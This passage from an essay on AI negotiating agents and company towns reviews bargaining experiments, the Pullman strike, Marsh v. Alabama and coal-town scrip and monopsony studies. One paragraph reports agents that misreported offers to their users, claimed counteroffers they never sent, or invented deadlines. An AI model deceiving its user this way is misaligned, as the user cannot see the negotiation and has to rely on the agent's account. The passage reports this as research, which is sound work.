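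Anthropic had secretly run the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one whose deals counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The p-values below give the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

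| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average item cost about $20, so the better model changed the price by roughly an eighth. A broken folding bike sold by the same person to the same buyer went for $38 when Haiku negotiated for the seller and $65 when Opus did.

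The price differences are transfers, since whatever a seller gained from a better agent, the buyer lost. The extra deals might have been a gain for everyone, but Opus users may just have made them before Haiku users could. The four runs produced 782 deals. The real run accounted for 186, and the three that did not count averaged 199. Two of those three used both Opus and Haiku agents, so the totals give no sign that weaker agents reduced the total number of deals.

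Haiku's users did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. They rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06. This casts doubt on Krier's view that users will soon abandon a poor agent. Ordinary users would probably find it even harder to notice one, because they see only the deal their agent made, while Anthropic's participants could compare the results of four markets side by side.

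Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because their initial asking prices were higher. Other evidence suggests that instructions matter. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the instructions for their agents, and the outcomes varied more than when people bargained directly.

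Project Deal was a pilot in which volunteers traded with colleagues, and some of them wanted above all to seem nice. It had no group of people who traded for themselves, so it shows what a better agent is worth compared with a worse one, but not what either is worth compared with no agent.

### Larger markets and newer models

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring an agent's value to its user. The researchers, at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which agents represented 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the order is worth $20 to her and her agent gets everything for $9, she gains $11. If the restaurant has no live music, the order is worth nothing to her and she loses the $9.

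The leading models did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without asking about anything else. When the agents received the three best matches, two models came close to the best possible result. This supports the economic argument, because the agents learned things by asking that they could not have learned from a menu.

When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, however, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents mostly contacted only a few of the businesses and tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave first offers a ten- to thirtyfold advantage over later ones. Whoever runs such a market could therefore favour a seller by delivering that seller's offer first, without altering anyone's agent.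 All these models now have successors, which may be less prone to accepting the first offer.

Better models may help sellers more than buyers, which would favour companies, since they usually sell and consumers usually buy. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller shifted the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer shifted it by up to 14.9 points. Project Deal found no such imbalance, perhaps because colleagues selling second-hand goods have little of the inside knowledge that a shop has about its products.

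Buyers with a weak agent paid up to 2 per cent more than buyers in negotiations between two strong agents, and sellers with a weak agent earned up to 14 per cent less. The average payment in that comparison was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect the sale of buildings. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with bigger budgets bargained less hard. Some revealed the budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. Connecting a bank account to an agent may carry the same risk.

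Newer models still have some of these faults. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. It compares agents that worked from written instructions with agents that could consult a user, played by another model. Being able to consult a user raised that side's payout by an average of 13.7 per cent. The gain disappeared when the user only gave replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

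Agents with a user present also misbehaved towards that user in 14.3 per cent of games. Some misreported the other side's offer, claimed to have sent a counteroffer they had not sent, or invented a deadline. This misbehaviour was not associated with better results. The user could not see the conversation between the agents, so she had to rely on her own agent's account of it.

The gains in Pan and colleagues' games were largest when the two sides divided a sum or settled a price, and close to zero in two games where each side could trade things it cared little about for things it wanted more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) offers a possible explanation: agents can usually state what the other side wants but do not reliably use it to trade concessions. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and realised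 95 per cent of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds where ideal bargainers would need 1.25, and only 66 per cent of the gains remained once the cost of delay was included.

The experiments support the claim that a good agent wins its user a larger share. They give less support to Coase's hope that easy bargaining will leave both sides better off.

### Who gets the better agent

If agents mainly win shares from each other, it matters how good an agent each person has. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) divide the differences between people into three kinds. Availability is whether someone can use an agent, which depends on price, language, skill and whether a company offers one where they live. Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, the outside tools and services it can reach, and how it tends to behave, since a pushy agent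 may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service. Quantity is how many agents someone can run. A person with fifty can approach fifty insurers at once, although Sharp and colleagues note that adding very similar agents brings less and less benefit.

In their view, dependence makes all these differences matter more. A person with a lawyer and an accountant can manage for a week without an agent, while someone with neither is more exposed when the service fails or gets worse. They expect most people to have access to basic agents, but inequality to continue in the most valuable uses.

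This need not leave poorer users worse off than they are now, because a basic agent may give them expertise they could never afford. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that weaker agents tend to lose, but adds that online platforms already have tremendous power over their users and that agents could greatly reduce this power. It discusses two remedies: baseline agents for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Such credentials might work between neighbours but are unlikely to work between a customer and her bank, since she cannot ask the bank to use a weaker agent. Krier suggests that governments or charities pay for baseline agents, much as the state pays for public defenders. Sharp and colleagues warn that a government that did this through a single provider could lock its citizens in to that company.

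Paid tiers turn differences between agents into a source of income for the provider. Suppose a company offers a model like Haiku free and one like Opus for $20 a month, and a buyer and a seller make ten deals a month with each other. By Project Deal's estimates, the buyer would save $24.50 a month by upgrading, so she pays the $20. The seller has now lost $24.50, and he can win back $26.80 by upgrading too. Prices end up 23 cents higher than they were when both used the free model, and the provider collects $40 a month. Neither can afford to go back alone, since each would lose more than the $20 saved. (This assumes that the two effects simply add up. Anthropic didn't run a market in which everyone had Haiku.)

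Whoever sets the tiers therefore influences which users win when their agents bargain with each other, and can earn money from both sides. Competition from rival providers could push the $20 down towards the cost of running the better model, but users would still feel pressure to buy it. At launch, Meta's paid plans for Muse mainly offered more usage, so in Sharp and colleagues' terms they differed more in quantity than in quality.

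A provider could also change some users' bargaining position by quietly moving them to a cheaper model, and it might get few complaints. Anthropic's employees did not know which model represented them until the experiment was over, and their ratings of the deals hardly differed by model.

### Bargaining with the provider

No agent in these experiments negotiated against the company that ran it. Anthropic supplied every agent in Project Deal but was not a party to any trade. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an agent will contest its own provider's price increase, seek a refund from it, or tell the user that a rival is cheaper.

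The closest study is *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), which models a platform, several sellers and a buyer's shopping agent. The platform and the sellers each learn to exploit the agent's biases, and their strategies align even though they never communicate. Antitrust authorities would find this hard to prosecute because they typically need evidence of coordination. The platform in the model can only influence what the agent sees, whereas the agent's provider could also retrain it.

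A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give the same complaint about a price rise to two agents, one run by the company that raised the price and one run by a competitor, and compare the refunds. They would have to do this without warning the company, which might otherwise make sure its agent did well.

Even a perfectly loyal agent might not achieve much for its user. In the bargaining formula, her share depends on her outside option, which skilful argument does not improve. Her agent could threaten to cancel the subscription, but the provider would know that she would lose the agent if she cancelled.

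## Pullman, Illinois: good housing under one owner, 1880 to 1907

One of the best-documented disputes between people and a company they depended on took place in Pullman, a company town on the southern edge of Chicago. The main employer, Pullman's Palace Car Company, built and operated railway sleeping cars and owned the town's housing, shops and services. It rented its workers better homes than most could have found nearby. The workers went on strike in 1894, and a federal commission questioned both sides.

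### Brick houses and one landlord

In 1880 the Pullman company bought 500 acres and built its works there, along with brick homes, churches, a hotel, an arcade and athletic grounds, according to *Pullman's Palace Car Company*, a chapter of the United States Strike Commission's 1894 report. In *The Strike at Pullman*, George Pullman, the company's president, and T. H. Wickes, its second vice-president, told the commission that the streets were paved and shaded and the houses had gas, taps, sinks and indoor toilets. Most houses in the neighbouring towns were wooden and had no sewers. The library held about 8,000 books and cost adults 25 cents a month. Most residents could not afford some of these comforts or did not want them. Of more than 1,000 wage earners who rented homes, only 122 used the gas.

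Residents had more freedom than people in many company towns. The company rented its shops to independent merchants instead of running a company store, and residents could also shop in the surrounding towns. The company had no powers of local government, which belonged to the village of Hyde Park and later to Chicago. But it owned the streets, sewers, water pipes and gasworks, and residents had no vote on how it ran them. They could not buy a house in the town or rent one from any other landlord. In a statement reprinted in *The Pullman Strike and Boycott*, the strikers complained that George Pullman could bar any tenant from walking on his streets.

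The company said it never sold a plot because a single sale could have let in saloons and spoiled the plan of the town. The state of Illinois later alleged that the company's hotel had a bar. Workers who wanted to own a home could buy one nearby, and 563 of the 3,284 people working in the car shops had done so by April 1894.

The company also paid a doctor to treat injured employees. He had to get a written statement from each patient about the cause of the injury, and he usually urged patients to accept whatever settlement the company offered. If a patient sued, the doctor usually testified for the company. The commission had no evidence that he had ever abused his patients' confidence, but they were in much the same position as a Meta user who relies on Meta's agent for advice about a dispute with Meta.

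None of this caused much trouble before June 1893. Wages were generally good, and the commission heard of no complaints about rents in those years. The company already had great power over its tenants by Emerson's measure, but it had not yet demanded anything they were likely to resist.

### The slump

Orders for new cars dried up in the summer of 1893, and by November the number of people working in Pullman had fallen from 5,816 to about 2,000. George Pullman then bid for contracts at or below cost, and by April 1894 he had brought it back up to about 4,200. He made these bids possible partly by cutting wages.

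The two sides disagreed about the size of the cuts. The United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike*, another chapter of the report, puts the average at about 25 per cent and adds that officers, managers and superintendents kept their full salaries. Wickes calculated 19 per cent for all shop workers and 22.8 per cent for skilled mechanics, whose average pay for a ten-hour day fell from $2.63 to $2.03. He pointed out that the selling prices of cars had fallen by 24 per cent.

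Some workers' pay fell far more than the average. Jennie Curtis, a seamstress, testified that she and her colleagues could make $2.25 a day in 1893, but that by the strike even the most experienced could make only 80 cents. The company had cut the rate for sewing one kind of carpet from $8.10 to $1.80. Wickes replied that the old rate had been a mistake, because even a slow worker could earn 50 cents an hour at it. He also said that workers on overpriced jobs held back their output because they knew high earnings would lead to a rate cut.

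The company did not reduce rents. Its records let us calculate how much two tenants had left after paying rent.

| Worker and period | Pay | Rent | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, half of September 1893 | $9.07 | $9.00 | $0.07 |
| Coombs, February 1894 | $60.00 | $15.71 | $44.29 |
| Coombs, March 1894 | $30.80 | $15.71 | $15.09 |
| Coombs, year to April 1894 | $345.68 | $188.52 | $157.16 |

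(Coombs's rent includes 71 cents a month for water, and the last row assumes that he paid the same all year.)

William Carwardine, a local minister, had publicised the painter's seven cents as the pay for twelve full days' work. Pullman and Wickes checked the painter's hours and found that he had worked fewer than 44, but the seven cents was correct. Coombs, with a wife and two children, had about $13 a month to live on after rent. His hourly rate had fallen by only about a seventh. The bigger problem was that the company could give him little more than half a normal year's work while his rent stayed the same. Some families took in lodgers to help pay the rent.

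Savings fell too. Pullman employees had $582,000 in the town's savings bank in July 1893 and $423,000 the following May, shortly before the strike.

### Were rent and wages separate?

The company argued that employing workers and renting them houses were separate businesses. It had not raised rents when wages rose, so it saw no reason to lower them when wages fell. It had planned to earn 6 per cent a year on its investment in the town but was earning only 3.82 per cent.

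The commission found that rents were 20 to 25 per cent higher than in Chicago or the surrounding towns for similar accommodation, leaving aside the town's beauty and sanitation. The company could have charged these rents and still earned little, because it had spent heavily on parks, streets and drains. Visitors admired the results, but the commission thought they were worth little in money to employees who lacked bread. A tenant who wanted a plainer house at a lower rent had to leave the town to find one.

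Most workers nevertheless lost less from high rent than from the wage cut. The average home in Pullman cost $10 a month, about $2 more than a similar one elsewhere by the commission's estimate. A skilled mechanic who worked 25 days a month lost $15 from the wage cut. Some of the strikers' other complaints about the company as landlord were also weak. They said it sold them water at a 500 per cent mark-up, but its accounts show that it roughly broke even on water until January 1894 and then lost money.

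The claim that the two businesses were separate is harder to defend. By its own figures, the company lost $52,069 on the contracts it won between August 1893 and May 1894. The company said it took them to keep its people employed. The commission thought it had acted mainly for its own benefit, partly to keep the rents coming in. If its 1,200 homes were all let at the average of $10 a month, they brought in $108,000 before expenses over those nine months, about twice the loss. Some tenants worked elsewhere and would have kept paying anyway, but a landlord without a factory could not have protected its rents by taking contracts at a loss.

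The company also denied that anyone had to live in the town, and said that fewer than a third of its shop workers were its tenants. That figure is correct but leaves out 1,135 lodgers, who bring the share of shop workers living in Pullman to about two thirds. The commission accepted that workers were formally free to live elsewhere, but found that while any company homes stood empty, the fear of losing work kept people in the town, because they believed the company favoured its tenants when work was short.

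It is less clear whether the company really favoured its tenants. After the strike it took back 461 of the 563 workers who owned homes outside the town, while the number of tenants on its books fell from 1,026 to 466. These figures suggest that it did not favour tenants, although tenants may have been more active in the strike or may have moved away. The belief that it favoured them would have kept people in Pullman even if it was wrong.

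Workers who bought houses nearby did not pay rent to George Pullman, but they still depended on him for work. He said that hundreds of homeowners needed their jobs to finish paying for their houses. This investment tied them to his wages and put them in a position rather like that of the printing press owner in Klein and colleagues' example.

### The strike

On 7 and 9 May 1894 a committee of about forty workers asked Wickes to restore the wages of early 1893. He promised to investigate their other complaints but refused the increase. On 10 May foremen laid off three committee members, which the company called a coincidence, and that night the local unions voted to strike. About 2,500 people walked out the next day, and the company sent home the 600 who had stayed.

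The Civic Federation of Chicago, a group of prominent citizens, twice asked the company to accept arbitration. The company's workers and the mayors of Chicago and Detroit also asked. George Pullman answered that there was nothing to arbitrate, because the car contracts were losing money and no outsider's opinion could change that. He offered to let the workers see the books.

He may well have been right about the contracts, but that did not settle who should bear the loss. He estimated that restoring the old wages would raise the loss to about a quarter of the $7,000 daily wage bill, or roughly $525,000 a year. In the year to July 1894 the company paid its shareholders $2.88 million, 14 per cent more than the year before. It could have borne the whole loss for a year and still paid them about four fifths of that amount. It also had nearly $25 million in undivided profits, which Pullman told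 the commission it had built up partly to meet conditions like these. Wickes replied that the company could not go on paying for unprofitable car-building out of the income from a different business. Over many years he would have been right, but the workers were asking for help in a slump, and arbitrators could have considered temporarily dividing the loss between wages, rents and dividends.

The strikers had little bargaining power. In Nash's terms, the company had a strong fallback without an agreement, because it was losing money on building cars and could stop while its sleeping cars kept earning money. The strikers had no wages and little chance of finding other work in a depression.

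Most of them had recently joined the American Railway Union, which admitted only white workers and claimed about 150,000 members. Its leaders had advised against the strike. On 26 June the union began a boycott of trains carrying Pullman's sleeping cars, which ran on about three quarters of the country's railway mileage. The boycott did threaten income the company cared about, but it also stopped much of the country's rail traffic, which brought in much stronger opponents. Twenty-four railways worked together against the boycott, a federal court forbade it, and the government sent in troops. Dozens of people died in the fighting around Chicago, according to the National Park Service's *The Strike of 1894*, and by mid-July the boycott had collapsed.

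The shops reopened in August, and by the 24th they employed 1,778 former workers and 559 new ones. The United States Strike Commission's *The American Railway Union* reports that anyone seeking work now had to leave the union. A worker could "work or quit on the terms offered", and had no other rights. In Hirschman's terms, the workers had exit without voice. However, the company made little effort to evict tenants or collect the rent they owed.

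The commissioners criticised strikes and boycotts, and thought the union had made a mistake in admitting the Pullman workers. But they urged employers to recognise unions and negotiate with them. They observe in the conclusions reprinted in Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike* that Chicago's 24 railways had stopped competing for switchmen, who still competed with each other for work. In their view, employers who combined in this way could not reasonably insist that each worker bargain alone.

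### The order to sell

The tenants eventually got the chance to own their homes because the company's legal powers were limited. The Illinois legislature had created the company in 1867 with a charter that allowed it to make, buy and operate railway cars, and to hold the land it needed for that business. The state's attorney general, Maurice Moloney, asked the courts to revoke the charter because the company had gone far beyond it.

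The Illinois Supreme Court's decision in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co* lists Moloney's charges against the company. The company rented homes to 12,000 people, owned churches, schools and a theatre, and let out most of a ten-storey building in central Chicago. It also sold bricks on the open market and pumped the town's sewage onto a farm that shipped vegetables as far as New Orleans. A lower court had sided with the company, but on 24 October 1898 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment, with three judges dissenting. It ordered the company to sell its non-industrial land.

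According to the National Park Service, the decision rested on the company's charter, which covered only manufacturing. High rents and the company's treatment of its tenants were not the legal issue, so a kinder landlord with the same charter could have lost the same case. Technology companies are less exposed to this kind of challenge because modern company charters usually permit any lawful business.

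The company soon sold the brickyard, but it obtained more time to sell the houses. Most were not sold until 1907, nine years after the ruling and thirteen after the strike. Residents had the first option to buy, but many of the 1894 tenants had presumably left by then.

The ruling did not raise wages. In 1904, with most of the houses still unsold, the company locked out its union workers and easily defeated them. Separating the landlord from the employer freed tenants from having to fear both at once, but it left the employer as strong as before.

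### Free speech on a company's pavement

A worker in a company town may also need the owner's permission to hand out a leaflet. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) arose in Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile owned by a shipbuilding company. A Jehovah's Witness was distributing religious literature on a company-owned sidewalk near the post office. The company required a permit and told her she would not get one. When she refused to leave, a deputy sheriff on the company's payroll arrested her, and the state convicted her of trespass.

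Alabama argued that the company could control people in Chickasaw as a homeowner controls guests. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that "ownership does not always mean absolute dominion". He reasoned that the more an owner opens property to the public for the owner's advantage, the more its users' rights limit the owner's. Chickasaw worked like any other town, and its residents needed uncensored information as much as other citizens did. A town council could not have banned the leaflets, so the state could not punish Grace Marsh for defying a company's ban. Justice Stanley Reed dissented, objecting that the decision let people stay on private property against the owner's will to spread their religious views.

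The decision protected the residents' freedom of speech and religion but did not reduce the company's power as a landlord. The Court accepted that under Alabama law the company could have closed the whole town to the public. In Pullman, the same rule might have protected a union organiser handing out leaflets, but it would not have lowered rents.

Later courts kept the rule in *Marsh* narrow. The Supreme Court extended it to a shopping centre in 1968 but abandoned that extension in 1976. The First Amendment restrains governments and binds a private company only in rare cases, such as when the company does a job that traditionally only governments have done. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court held that hosting other people's speech is not such a job. The following year, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Prager University, a conservative media organisation,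 that YouTube had violated its free-speech rights by restricting its videos. The judges held that *Marsh* applied only to companies that exercise the full range of a town's powers, so it did not cover YouTube, even though the site was open to the public and enormously popular.

Judges decided these cases by how closely the company resembled a government, not by how much people depended on it. People in Chickasaw could speak on a public highway thirty feet from the shops, whereas someone whose whole audience is on YouTube may have no comparable alternative. But a video-maker can publish on another site without moving house. Judges also have to consider the platform's own freedom of speech, since the Supreme Court reasoned in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression.

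If a provider's terms forbade agents to organise users against the provider, *Marsh* would probably not protect American users, but a new law might. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed California to protect some speech in private shopping centres under the state constitution, although the federal Constitution does not require that protection.

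## Coal company towns and the company store

A worker in Pullman could at least buy his groceries from an independent merchant. In many coal towns of southern Appalachia, the mining company owned every house and ran the only store. About four fifths of mine workers in southern West Virginia lived in company towns in the 1920s, compared with 8.5 per cent in Indiana and Illinois, according to the National Park Service's *Historic Resource Study* of Kay Moor, a mining town in the state's New River Gorge. The region had few roads or villages when the mines opened, so companies had to provide housing and food to attract miners.

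### A fortnight's pay

Winthrop Lane, who reported from the coal fields for the New York Evening Post, explains in *Civil War in West Virginia* (1921) that a miner's house came with his job, and he could lose it if he lost the job. Every two weeks the company gave him a statement of his earnings and subtracted what he owed. A four-room house usually cost $8 a month. Electric light, coal for the grate, the company doctor, the hospital and the sharpening of his tools came to about $5 more, even if he was never ill. The company also subtracted his purchases at the company store and paid him the rest in cash.

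Between paydays a miner could draw scrip, which was metal tokens or coupons that the company accepted at its own store and sometimes at its cinema or pool room. If he had earned $22 since the last payday, he could draw up to $22 in scrip, and the company deducted what he drew from his next pay. Scrip was more like early pay than a loan, since the company already owed him the money, but he had to spend it with the company. One superintendent told Lane that fewer people would have come to his theatres if they had been unable to pay in scrip.

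A miner who needed cash before payday could sell his scrip at a loss. *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?* (Fishback, 1986) cites a federal report that saloons, shopkeepers and others in West Virginia bought scrip at 65 to 85 per cent of its face value in 1908. To get $10, a miner gave up about $12 to $15 in scrip. Most companies forbade such sales.

### Did miners live in debt?

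Tennessee Ernie Ford's "Sixteen Tons", a No. 1 hit in 1955, is about a miner who goes deeper into debt every day and can't die because he owes his soul to the company store. The payroll company ADP still repeats this picture in *Coal company scrip paid to miners often left them deep in debt*.

The payrolls that researchers have found mostly do not show the debt described in the song. Lane obtained a sworn list of 266 men's pay for the second half of November 1920. On average, they earned $79.31 and owed the company $26.16, so they took home about two thirds of their earnings in cash. One man received only $7.25 out of $107.50 and another $6.45 out of $72, but nobody on the list ended the fortnight in debt. At Kay Moor in May 1903, scrip accounted for a little under a third of total wages. Lane warned that one payroll could not show what was typical, and he reported that men sometimes owed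 the company money on payday, especially when work was slack.

The economic historian Price Fishback drew on broader evidence: a federal survey of store prices from 1922, earlier reports by immigration investigators, and the records of the Stonega Coke and Coal Company, which employed about 1,400 men in Virginia in 1915. He found that miners were generally not in debt to the store and did not receive all their pay in scrip. The economist Lawrence Boyd, citing Fishback in a survey of the research, adds that companies seldom carried a debt for more than two weeks and that most miners had no more than 60 per cent of their pay deducted for scrip. Losing 60 per cent would still leave a family little cash for anything the company didn't sell. Some companies may also have lent more freely than Lane describes, since Appalachian History's *Company Store Scrip* (2018) calls scrip an advance against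 wages not yet earned.

The 1922 survey, by the United States Coal Commission, also allows a check on whether the stores overcharged.

| Comparison | Price difference |
|---|---|
| Stores in the New River district and in the city of Charleston | About 9% higher in New River |
| Stores in the Kanawha district and in Charleston | About 5% higher in Kanawha |
| Company and independent stores in southern West Virginia | 4.2% higher in company stores |
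| Company and independent stores in Alabama | 7% higher in company stores |

In the other mining districts, prices were no higher than in the nearest city. Transport explains part of the gap with Charleston, since rail freight to the New River district accounted for about half of the difference in flour prices. Fishback interpreted the 4.2 per cent difference in food prices as the most that a company store could charge for being close by. Food took about 45 per cent of a miner's budget in southern West Virginia, so a family that spent $100 a month would have saved about $1.80 by buying all its food at an independent store, if it could reach one.

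Comparing food prices misses overcharges on other goods. Miners bought their own explosives, and a 1913 article reported that companies sold them black powder at an average mark-up of 62 per cent. Many mine operators told the 1910 census that they lost money on coal and survived by selling goods and services to their employees. Stonega's stores were profitable but not extraordinarily so, with net profits of 10 to 15 per cent of sales from 1910 to 1915 and about 6 per cent from 1916 to 1929.

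Companies could also raise prices while miners were focused on their wages. Samuel Montgomery, a state commissioner who sympathised with the miners, told Lane that in one wage settlement he mediated during the First World War, the two sides agreed at one o'clock on a Sunday morning, and by Tuesday the store had raised its prices by exactly enough to absorb the wage increase. Fishback accepts that such timing could be profitable, because a miner can keep track of his wage more easily than the prices of everything in the store. An agent's provider could do something similar by announcing a cheaper subscription and then reducing what it includes.

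### Why a store monopoly might be worth little

Fishback's explanation is that the company had a monopoly over groceries in its own town but not over jobs in the region. Suppose two mines each pay $80 a fortnight, but one charges $3 more for the same food. That mine has to raise its pay to $83 or its miners will leave for the other. One non-union operator, Jairus Collins, cut his store prices "to the bone" to attract workers when business was good.

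The same reasoning applies to rents. *The Rise and Fall of Company Towns* (Singh, 2023) reports Fishback's finding that miners demanded roughly a dollar more in monthly wages for each extra dollar of monthly rent. He also found that wages were about 3.4 per cent lower at companies with exceptional sanitation, such as flush toilets. Miners in the better towns thus paid for some of their comfort through lower wages, even if their rent was low.

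All this requires miners to move, and they did. *Operations of "Unfettered" Labor Markets* (Fishback, 1998) gives national figures, which the strongly pro-market blog Bet On It quotes in *Unfettered*. In 1921 the number of men who left a coal company's payroll for more than a month averaged about 115 per cent of the workforce, almost the same rate as in smaller manufacturing firms before the war. Some jobs must have changed hands several times. Between 16 and 37 per cent of the recruits whose journeys Stonega paid for left without working at all, often for other mines. Marketplace's *In a company town, how much power does the company have?* cites a 1923 report that miners in company towns quit at twice the rate of workers in other industries. The two comparisons with other industries conflict, but neither suggests that debt kept miners from leaving.

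High turnover is weaker evidence that miners had good alternatives, because the 115 per cent figure includes those whom companies laid off or fired for joining a union. It also includes men who left one bad camp for another.

Renting may have made it easier for miners to leave. Fishback notes that a miner who bought a house beside an isolated mine would have given his employer power over him and risked losing his savings when the mine closed. Pullman's homeowners were in roughly that position. A miner who rented had less security but could take his furniture and skills elsewhere.

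### Testing for monopsony

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony, and textbooks often give the isolated mining town as an example, because the mine is the only buyer of labour there. Boal and Ransom, in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, explain how to measure such an employer's power. Suppose it cuts wages by 1 per cent. If everyone leaves, it has no power over wages. If only 5 per cent leave, it will profit most by holding the wage down until the last worker's output is worth a fifth more than his pay. In general,

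(value of the last worker's output − wage) ÷ wage = 1 ÷ percentage of workers lost after a 1 per cent wage cut.

In *Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining*, Boal (1995) applied this idea to non-union mining in West Virginia's counties from 1897 to 1932. An employer that cut wages by 1 per cent would have lost at least 2 per cent of its workforce within the year and most of it eventually. By the formula, an employer considering only the current year could pay $2 for work worth $3, a gap of 50 per cent. An employer that planned ahead would also consider the men it would lose later. If it gave about a tenth of the weight to the 50 per cent gap and the rest to a long-run gap close to zero, the average would be about 5 per cent. Boal thinks such employers would have held wages down by about that much at most.

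His result depends on the employer caring about the future. The average coal town lasted only 20 to 25 years, and a company that expected to close its mine soon had less to lose by treating people badly. Klein and colleagues identified the same weakness in reputation as a safeguard. The 5 per cent is also an average over years, so it doesn't show how much a miner could lose if his wages fell and he needed a few months to find another job.

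### Boyd's contrary evidence

Boyd (1993), in *The economics of the coal company town*, found that miners did worse where company towns predominated. The Coal Commission had declined to compare living standards across districts, partly because mountaineers, Slovaks, Italians and black Alabamians lived so differently. But about 90 per cent of the items in the Commission's price lists also appeared in other districts, so Boyd used them to build a common index of food prices. Food was as much as 15 per cent cheaper in districts with few company towns, such as those in Illinois and Ohio. After adjusting incomes for these prices, Boyd found that miners in a district like Illinois earned roughly 70 per cent more than miners where company towns predominated.

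Boyd's finding does not directly contradict Fishback's or Boal's, because Boyd compared whole districts. Fishback's 4.2 per cent comes from comparing company stores with independent stores in the same area, and Boal asked whether miners would leave an employer that cut wages. If every mine in southern West Virginia paid badly, a miner could move freely among them and still be poor. Boyd concluded that miners were mobile within districts but not between them.

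The main problem with his comparison is that Illinois differed in other ways, most importantly in having a strong union. Boal told Marketplace that a unionised miner could earn 30 to 40 per cent more than a non-unionised one in certain periods. If food in Illinois was the full 15 per cent cheaper, a 70 per cent advantage in real income means an advantage of about 45 per cent in money income. The union might therefore explain most of the difference in money incomes. The rest could reflect how many days the mines worked, or the cost of food and housing in remote valleys.

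But company towns also made it easier to keep the union out, so the union is not a completely separate explanation. Fishback and Boal show that competition limited what one mine could do to its own workers. It did much less about conditions that the non-union mines shared. In the same way, being able to change providers easily protects a user well against one provider raising its price alone, but does little against a licence term that every provider uses.

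Boyd also tested for monopsony within West Virginia, using county data for 1901 to 1910. Where a few employers dominated a county, trackmen earned lower daily wages, but miners did not. He thinks the trackmen were mostly boys and young men, while the miners were men in their prime. His result for miners agrees with Boal's. His result for trackmen suggests that an employer can have power over some of its workers even when others can easily leave.

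### Illinois mines and Costa Rican bananas

Newer research finds more employer power in some places. Rubens (2024), in *Labor Market Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption*, studied Illinois coal mines between 1884 and 1902. He estimated how the mines' output depended on workers and machines, what buyers would pay for coal, and how readily miners supplied labour. He used these estimates to work out how mine owners and the miners' union divided the industry's surplus. The owners' share rose from a third in 1890 to almost half by 1902.

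Rubens's share of almost half can't be compared directly with Boal's 5 per cent, because Boal's figure is a percentage of the wage and Rubens's is a share of the surplus. If the surplus is small, half of it may be only a few per cent of the wage. Rubens also studied an earlier period, another state and an industry in which a union bargained with employers. In Nash's terms, the owners went from a poor bargain to an almost equal one.

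Rubens complicates the usual case against employer power. Mine owners have less reason to buy new machinery if they expect miners to capture the gains, a hold-up problem in which the employer is the victim. In his model, a substantial increase in the owners' power (one standard deviation) raises the use of coal-cutting machines by 21 per cent, but it also lowers output by 21 per cent and leaves workers about 32 per cent worse off. Some power for the investor may encourage investment without making the weaker side better off. AI providers could similarly argue that their power encourages investment in data centres, and that claim would need similar checking.

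A study of banana plantations is more favourable to large employers. The United Fruit Company held a large land concession in Costa Rica until 1984. In *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2019) compared places just inside the concession with similar places just outside it, along parts of the boundary whose location they consider effectively random. Using censuses from 1973 to 2011, they found that living standards were higher inside and that the advantage persisted after the company left.

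Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten's explanation resembles Fishback's. They report from company documents that United Fruit invested heavily in schools and health care because it worried about attracting and keeping enough workers. It invested more where workers could more easily move. In a brief on the study, they caution that a company like this can make an area worse off when its workers have nowhere else to go.

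The study compared people's living standards with those of their neighbours. It did not measure how much of the value of their work they received, so United Fruit could have raised living standards and still kept most of the gains. Zuckerberg could fairly cite it as evidence that a dominant company may do lasting good, provided he also accepted the condition about moving.

### Five days' notice

A miner who lost his job for complaining could also lose his home. Magnusson (1920), in *Housing by Employers in the United States*, analysed 57 company leases for the federal government. Twenty-six gave the tenant five days' notice or less, including eight that required no notice. About half ended the tenancy when the job ended, which cancelled whatever notice they promised. One required the tenant to leave within five days if a strike stopped work. Five let the company keep visitors off its land,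 and since the whole town was private property, anyone who entered was technically a trespasser.

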